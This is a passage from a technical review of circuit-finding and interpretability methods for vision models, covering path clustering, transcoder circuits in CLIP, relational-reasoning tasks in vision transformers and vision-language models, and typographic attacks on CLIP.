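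Training the gates can also introduce errors, because a gate can amplify a channel up to tenfold and so create a path that the original network doesn't use. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar et al., 2021) instead selects pathways by how much each neuron contributes to the response.

A simpler approach is to cluster the activations. *PathFinder* (2022) clusters the images at each layer and then links the clusters, so that each image follows a path from one cluster to the next. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) tested a similar method on a network trained to tell cats from dogs. They had planted a shortcut in the training images by putting a red patch on most of the cats and a blue patch on most of the dogs. Nearly all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths.

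| Path through four layers | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue on all but 2 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,531 | 41 | Red on all but 5 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

At least 50 of the 52 cats on the first path had a blue patch, so the paths grouped these images by this cue rather than by label. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, which confirmed that it relied on the patch. They describe the paths as correlational. The causal evidence came from changing the colours, which they knew to do because they had added the cue themselves.

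*PURE* (2024) comes closer to DCD-Cluster because it groups images by attribution scores, though it explains single neurons instead of classes. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, it computes how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. It then clusters these contributions with k-means and splits the neuron into "virtual" neurons, one for each cluster. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be split into two, since different neurons in the layer below should activate it in each case.

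### Paths through 3,000 icon circuits

The largest collection of single-image circuits in this line of research comes from *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, by Jing Ding and colleagues. They ask how CLIP and DINOv2 get from an icon to an abstract concept such as "angry". They hypothesize that the models go through concrete things that stand for the concept, such as fire or an upset face. The 3,000 icons fall into three equal sets: pictures without the concept's name, pictures with it, and icons consisting mainly of the written name.

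The nodes of their circuits are transcoder features. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output as follows:

z = top-k(W·x + b), and MLP(x) ≈ D·z + c.

Here x is the MLP's input, W determines which patterns activate the features, and D determines what each feature adds to the output. The top-k operation keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Ding and colleagues used 49,152 features per layer, with at most 1,024 active at once. Replacing all 12 MLPs in CLIP with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only slightly, from 74.3% to 72.9%.

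They traced each circuit backwards from the concept's logit, following only positive contributions, so the circuits leave out features that lower the logit. At each step, they divided the credit in proportion to the size of the contributions. For example, if two features contribute 3 and 1 to the logit, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit. The circuits had 162 feature nodes on average, ranging from 16 to 643.

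Ding and colleagues then clustered the paths through these circuits. They kept the 199,140 paths that carried most of the credit and described each by the kinds of features along it: colours and shapes, objects, abstract ideas, or text. Some groups consisted mainly of colour and shape features throughout, and others mainly of object features. For icons consisting of the written name, CLIP had a clearly separate group of paths that began with colours and shapes and ended with text. CLIP apparently reads the word in these icons, which is plausibly a second mechanism for the same label.

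The researchers had already separated the icons by whether they contained the name and clustered each set independently, so the clustering did not discover this division. Their labelling also favours the result, because a feature can count as text only when the icon contains the relevant text. But the same analysis found much weaker text paths in DINOv2, a model trained without captions, so the labelling can't explain the whole difference.

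The boundaries between groups were less clear outside the text icons. Ding and colleagues tried between 2 and 28 groups, and three standard measures of cluster quality did not give the same best number. They concluded that the paths are closer to a continuum and chose 20 groups as a convenient number to inspect. These are groups of paths rather than images, and an icon with any paths in the analysis had 86 on average, so a single icon can belong to many groups. Grouping the icons by mechanism would require another step, such as describing each icon by its mixture of path types.

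### A proposal for one ImageNet class

Nobody seems to have carried out the full procedure on an image classifier: grouping photographs, finding a circuit for each group and testing whether the circuits transfer between groups. The following proposal describes how it could work on the zebra class.

1. Take 1,000 zebra photographs that a ViT classifies correctly, and make an inpainted version of each without the zebra. Use 600 to find the groups and circuits, 200 to choose K and 200 for testing.
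2. On each of the 600, estimate how much every edge contributes to the zebra logit.
3. Compress the vectors and cluster them, trying several values of K.
4. Run Vi-CD, from Żukowska and colleagues, separately on each group.
5. Test every circuit on all 200 test photographs, measuring how much of the zebra logit it recovers as well as whether the label is right.

The second step is the weakest because EAP-IG did much worse than Vi-CD at finding class circuits, so its scores may group the photographs badly. Patching each of the roughly 2,000 edges directly would take 1.2 million runs for 600 photographs. That is slow but possible for a base-size model, though it would still miss edges when others compensate for their loss.

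Researchers would also have to choose between scoring edges and scoring features. Scoring features might separate zebras at noon from zebras at dusk even if the model processes both in the same way. Scoring Vi-CD's edges could instead group images that the model processes differently, because two routes through different heads of a layer could look identical.

### Testing the groups

The main test is whether each group's circuit fails on the other group's images. Suppose group A's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B, while B's circuit has 0.85 on B and 0.35 on A. If circuits from random groups of the same sizes score about 0.8 on every photograph, the classifier probably uses different mechanisms for A and B. The evidence would be weaker if only one circuit failed on the other group, or if the test showed only that the two circuits share few edges.

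The groups should also recur on new images. To test this, one could cluster two separate sets of zebra photographs and use each clustering to sort a third set. Both clusterings should put the same photographs together. If zebra photographs vary gradually from close-up to distant herd, k-means will still divide them, but the boundary may move from sample to sample. *PURE* assigns a new image to the group with the nearest centre, and the same rule could work here, although Rai and colleagues consider assigning new examples an open problem. The assigned group's circuit should then also be the most faithful one on the new photograph.

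It is harder to rule out that the groups merely sort photographs by background or pose. *End-To-End Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two parallel paths and trained gates that control how information moves between them. In an early layer, the gates had similar values for a hummingbird against a blue background and an electric ray in water, but different values for a hummingbird against a green background. Grouping images by these gates would sort them by background colour.

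The inpainted images keep the background, so they should reduce this problem. But the method could then miss a group of photographs that the model recognises by the savanna. A second round with a different corrupted input, such as median activations, might reveal such a group.

Editing the photographs would be a more direct test. Researchers could place the same zebra in front of grass and in front of a wall, and recompute the edge scores for each image. If the photograph changes groups but both groups' circuits explain it equally well before and after the edit, the groups reflect background rather than mechanism.

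Grouping images by pose can be correct, because a network can have separate mechanisms for different poses, as InceptionV1 does for dog heads. Mirroring zebra photographs can test this, because it reverses the direction the zebra faces and changes almost nothing else. If the mirrored photographs switch groups and neither group's circuit works on the other group's images, grouping by pose is correct.

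### Giving a group a meaning

Even if a group passes these tests, the method returns only a list of photographs and a circuit. Someone still has to work out what the photographs have in common and how the circuit uses it. Rai and colleagues could compare their groups with the variants they had written themselves, such as sentences with two or three names, but photographs of zebras don't come with a list of variants.

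Looking at the photographs in a group suggests what the group represents but seldom settles it. The group of tench photographs with anglers could reflect the people, their hands, the way they hold the fish or how much of the picture the fish fills. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used a large language model to describe the concepts at the points where paths diverge, which saves work but leaves the same ambiguity. Choosing between the explanations would require editing the pictures, for example by removing the angler and leaving the fish unchanged, and seeing which change moves a photograph out of the group.

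Some groups may have no short description, a problem that Rai and colleagues also leave open. Such a group could still be real, and researchers could use its circuit to predict which edges the model needs on a new photograph from the group. But without a description, they would not know what to change in the photograph to make the model use a different mechanism.

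## Can researchers build visual tasks with a known structure?

Researchers who group photographs by mechanism have to work out afterwards what the photographs in each group have in common. If they make the pictures themselves, as Wang and colleagues made their IOI sentences, they know from the start what varies from picture to picture and what the right answer depends on. Researchers have tried this with coloured shapes, words written across photographs, and questions in both text and picture versions.

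### Same or different

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on two tasks with synthetic pictures. In the simpler task, each picture shows two small objects on a white background, and the model must classify them as "same" or "different". There are 16 shapes and 16 colours, which gives 256 possible objects. Two objects are the same only if they match in both shape and colour.

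In the harder task, relational matching, the picture shows two pairs of objects. The right answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. The model therefore has to compare the results of two comparisons, which children under six find difficult.

In the models with 16-pixel patches, each object fits inside a block of four patches, so no patch contains parts of two objects. In the matching task, one pair is always in the top left corner. The researchers shifted the objects slightly within their blocks and added noise to the colours, so that a model couldn't succeed by comparing single pixels.

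The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained models on 6,400 pictures per task and trained a sixth from scratch. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and MAE learned by filling in hidden patches. After training the models on the simpler task, the researchers also tested whether they could compare objects in realistic computer-rendered scenes, which the models had never seen. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on every test.

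| Earlier training | Same or different | Relational matching | Rendered scenes | Two stages of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | Yes |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | Yes |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | Loosely |
| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | No |
| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | No |
| None | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | No |

The last column comes from an analysis of the attention heads. For each head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went to patches outside that object. In CLIP, most heads in the first half of the model attended within an object, and most later heads attended outside it. Attention within objects peaked in layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked in layer 6 for the simpler task and in layer 5 for relational matching. In relational matching, attention between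 the pairs peaked after layer 5. They call the early part of the model the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage.

### Changing one property at a time

Attention patterns show where information can move, but not how the model uses it. Lepori and colleagues therefore edited the activations in three ways.

First, they exchanged single properties. Suppose a picture shows a red object and a blue one of the same shape, so the right answer is "different". The researchers searched for the directions in the residual stream that represent colour, then replaced the blue object's values along these directions with those of a red object from another picture. If the model stores colour separately from shape, its answer should change to "same". This worked for both colour and shape in CLIP's early layers but not from layer 5 on, presumably because the model had already compared the objects.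 A search like this can find directions that the model doesn't normally use, as the researchers acknowledge, but a control experiment supported their interpretation.

They then gave both objects colours or shapes that don't exist, by inserting new vectors along the same directions. Two identical vectors should produce "same", and two different ones "different". The edit worked best with sums of real colour or shape vectors and less well with blends of them. It had little success with vectors sampled to resemble real ones, and none with random vectors. The model's comparison therefore extends beyond a memorised list of objects, but not to arbitrary inputs.

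For relational matching, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a pair's activations whether it matches. This gave them one direction for "same" and another for "different". When they added the "different" direction to a matching pair in layer 5, the model reliably treated the pair as non-matching. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect. In deeper layers, the classifier could still predict whether the pair matched, but adding the direction no longer changed the model's answer, so information can remain in the activations after the model has stopped using it there.

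These experiments were possible because the task provides the same four things as IOI. Only shapes, colours and positions vary, so there is a template. Changing one object's colour gives a matched counterfactual. The researchers know which patches contain which object, even though the objects move from picture to picture. A person can also state the procedure, which is to find each object's shape and colour, compare the objects and, for relational matching, compare the results. The search for the colour directions depends on having such a procedure in advance.

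Lepori and colleagues describe the stages and what they compute, but leave finding the responsible heads and MLPs to future research, so the result isn't a circuit. Class circuits, by contrast, show which connections are involved but not what those connections do.

### Where the models failed

The model trained from scratch never learned relational matching. To find out why, Lepori and colleagues added two training objectives. One encouraged the model to store shape and colour in separate halves of its layer 3 activations. The other encouraged heads to attend within objects in early layers, then between the objects of a pair, and finally between pairs. The training data in these experiments contained only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour.

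Either objective alone raised accuracy on the simpler task from 76.5% to about 94%. On relational matching, accuracy was 54.4% with only the first objective, 50.1% with only the second, and 94.1% with both. So a model can fail because it represents the objects badly or because it doesn't compare them properly. Accuracy on new combinations of shape and colour was still only 77.4%.

But a model can solve the tasks without the two stages. MAE reached 93.4% on relational matching without showing them, a higher accuracy than that of the ImageNet model that loosely showed them. DINOv2 showed the stages on the rendered scenes, but its accuracy was at chance, so the stages aren't sufficient either. Researchers have to check each model separately, even for a task with an obvious procedure.

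### Relations in vision-language models

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) tests vision-language models on a related task without training them for it. Each trial shows two sample pictures with a made-up name such as "XXX", and the model has to choose which of two other pictures is also an XXX. One option shows new objects in the samples' pattern, such as small, large, small. The other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the test measures whether a model tends to match by relation or by object.

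The researchers made the pictures to specification, so they could change one factor and hold the rest constant. When they raised the number of objects per picture from 2 to 20, the share of trials in which the model InternVL3-14B chose the relation rose from 10% to 83%.

They then compared the activations for the four pictures in each layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the samples' activations were more similar to those of the picture with the same objects in roughly the first 30% of the layers, and to those of the picture with the same relation after that. This switch did not occur in the smallest Qwen3.5 model. The order in Qwen3.5-9B resembles that of the perceptual and relational stages in CLIP.

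Minegishi and colleagues searched for the responsible heads using activation patching on another model, Gemma-4-26B. The clean and corrupted inputs contained the same pictures but gave the two options in opposite order, so the relational answer changed from A to B. Two heads stood out, one in layer 28 that moved the model away from the relational answer when patched, and one in layer 12 that moved it towards that answer. The researchers interpret these as a relational head and an object head.

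This counterfactual changes only the order of the options, so a head could have a large effect by passing on the letter of an answer that other components have already chosen. The layer 12 head might also resemble the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which lower the score of the right answer without supporting a particular alternative.

The researchers also set the outputs of the three strongest relational heads to zero, and the accuracy of the model's direct answers fell to chance. When they let the same model reason step by step before answering, it chose the relation in 100% of trials. So the model has at least one other way to reach the answer, and the heads account only for direct answers. Minegishi and colleagues use "circuit" loosely, for layers and heads with a measurable role, and don't claim to have found a complete subgraph.

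### Words written on photographs

A typographic attack adds a misleading word to a picture. CLIP is vulnerable because it learned from images with captions. It may classify a photograph of a dog as an orange if someone writes "orange" on the photograph. The pictures with and without the word form a matched pair of ordinary photographs.

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD on such pairs to find circuits in OpenCLIP. The picture with the word is the clean input and the picture without it is the corrupted one, so the circuit consists of the edges through which the word affects the prediction. They tried 29 words and found circuits for 13 that worked well as attacks.

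They then suppressed the effect of the writing along the circuit's edges, and chose the strength so that attacks succeeded about 90% less often. The fall in successful attacks is therefore partly a result of this choice. It is more informative to ask how many correct predictions returned. When the word was large, they got these results:

| Result | No writing | Writing | Writing, circuit suppressed |
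|---|---|---|---|
| Right class ranked first | 57.0% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Right class in the top five | 81.9% | 69.9% | 75.9% |

Suppressing the circuit recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, or half when counting the top five predictions. For "orange", the most effective word, accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. The writing may cause some of the remaining loss by covering part of the picture, although the researchers placed it so that it didn't hide the whole object.

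Suppressing only the edges that lead into early layers made the attacks much less successful, so information about the writing apparently starts to spread early in the model. As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of edges outside the circuit. This didn't reduce the attacks' success until it had badly damaged the model's accuracy, and strong suppression up to the middle layers made the attacks more successful. These results are good evidence that the circuit carries the effect of the writing.

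Of the four things IOI supplied, the attack best restores the counterfactual. It restores the template only partly, because the researchers control the word and its placement but the photographs vary as much as before. Positions line up within a pair, but they line up across pairs only if the writing falls in similar places, such as along the border.

One can also guess that the model reads the word and matches it to a class, and that this evidence outweighs the evidence from the object. But this algorithm doesn't explain why large writing succeeded in 56.5% of cases with "orange" and never with "projectile", which is also the name of an ImageNet class. The circuit also doesn't show which components read the letters and which connect the word to the class.

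### The same question in words and in pictures

Researchers can also start from a language task and make a picture version of it. *Same Task, Different Circuits* does this for five tasks and three vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

| Task | Text version | Picture version | What the model must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of objects | A picture of the objects | The number of one kind |
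| Arithmetic | A calculation such as "56 + 14" | The calculation on a white background | The result |
| Spatial ordering | A description of coloured objects | A rendered scene of them | The colour of the object in a given position |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | A fact, such as the landmark's country |
| Sentiment | A caption | The scene | Happy, sad or neutral |

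The researchers divided each prompt into data (the picture or the text that replaces it), the query (the question), and generation (the last position, where the model produces its answer). They estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP neuron at each position with the method behind EAP-IG, then kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. On average, this circuit contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures, which have more positions to cover.

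To compare the two circuits for a task, they measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity and corrected it for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap).

For example, if two circuits overlap by 0.45 and random circuits of the same sizes by 0.11, the corrected value is 0.34 / 0.89 = 0.38. The average was 38% at the generation position, 12% at the query positions, and close to zero at the data positions. The low overlap at the query positions is surprising because the query has the same words in both versions.

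Different components can still perform the same function, so the researchers swapped parts between the text and picture circuits. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the query parts or the generation parts, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped the data parts. So the model apparently handles the question and the answer in similar ways for both versions, but processes pictures and text differently. The overlap scores alone would not have shown this, because the two circuits shared few components in both the query and the data parts.

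This difference suggested a way to improve the models, which did worse on pictures than on text. The researchers found that a picture's activations become more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, after much of the information has moved to the question and the answer. They therefore ran the model once, copied the picture's late activations into earlier layers, and ran it again. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap to text.

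The gain could have come just from processing the input twice. To check this, the researchers did the same with the text versions, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. They also tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one, so the search may account for some of the improvement. Factual recall from photographs improved little.

These tasks have a template because the type of information at each text position is fixed and the researchers discard prompts that don't fit. They also align the question and the answer, even between text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The researchers can't match a word in a list to a single image patch, so they ignored position when they compared the data parts.

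The counterfactual is weaker than in IOI because it is a random prompt from the same task with a different answer. For factual recall, it could be a photograph of a different landmark, taken from another angle in different light. How much we know about the algorithm also depends on the task. Counting and arithmetic have a clear procedure, but recognising a landmark or the mood of a scene raises the same problem as recognising a zebra.

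### What a clear task costs

IOI tests something that GPT-2 small had already learned from ordinary text. Lepori and colleagues had to teach their models to compare objects, so the mechanism may have appeared only during fine-tuning. An ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't need to detect whether two objects in a picture are the same. It might contain parts of the mechanism, such as separate directions for shape and colour, but studying the fine-tuned model can't show whether it does.

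Vision-language models don't need the special training because a prompt can define the task, but this makes them less like a plain classifier. The circuits in *Same Task, Different Circuits* include the processing of the question and the answer, which happens in the part of the model that produces language. By then, a separate image encoder has turned the picture into vectors and may have already done much of the work of recognising a banana. The researchers also used only fairly simple questions, since a circuit means little if the model usually gets the answer wrong.

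Synthetic pictures also leave out the variation that makes photographs difficult to analyse. Of the six models that Lepori and colleagues tested, only CLIP could still compare objects in the rendered scenes. Minegishi and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they varied the exact colours and sizes of their shapes within each category, so that a red object was still red. With the strongest variation, the share of relational choices fell from about 75% to about 50% in a smaller Gemma model, but only from about 100% to 92% in the larger one. A mechanism that works on uniform shapes may therefore contribute less in more varied pictures.

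Some evidence suggests that components found in a narrow task also matter in other tasks. Minegishi and colleagues switched off the three strongest relational heads while two Gemma models solved puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. This reduced accuracy more than switching off three random heads. However, ARC puzzles consist of small grids of coloured cells, which are closer to the shapes in the original task than to photographs, although the researchers describe such benchmarks as naturalistic. The comparison with random heads is also a weak test.

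Typographic attacks come closest to ordinary classification, because the photographs are real and the model needs no extra training. But their circuits show how a written word changes the prediction, not how the model recognises the object in the photograph. If we write "zebra" on a photograph of a church, the circuit can show how the writing makes the model predict "zebra", but we would learn little from it about how stripes, outline or grass lead to the same prediction for a real zebra.

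IOI is also narrow, and its circuit doesn't explain how GPT-2 writes an ordinary paragraph. The circuit became more useful when researchers found that GPT-2 uses many of the same heads for a task about coloured objects. Researchers could run a similar test in vision by identifying the heads that compare objects in fine-tuned CLIP, then switching off the same heads in the original model while it classifies photographs. Accuracy might fall more for classes with repeated parts, such as honeycombs, than for other classes. Switching off other heads that are equally active on the same photographs would show whether the effect is specific to the heads that compare objects.
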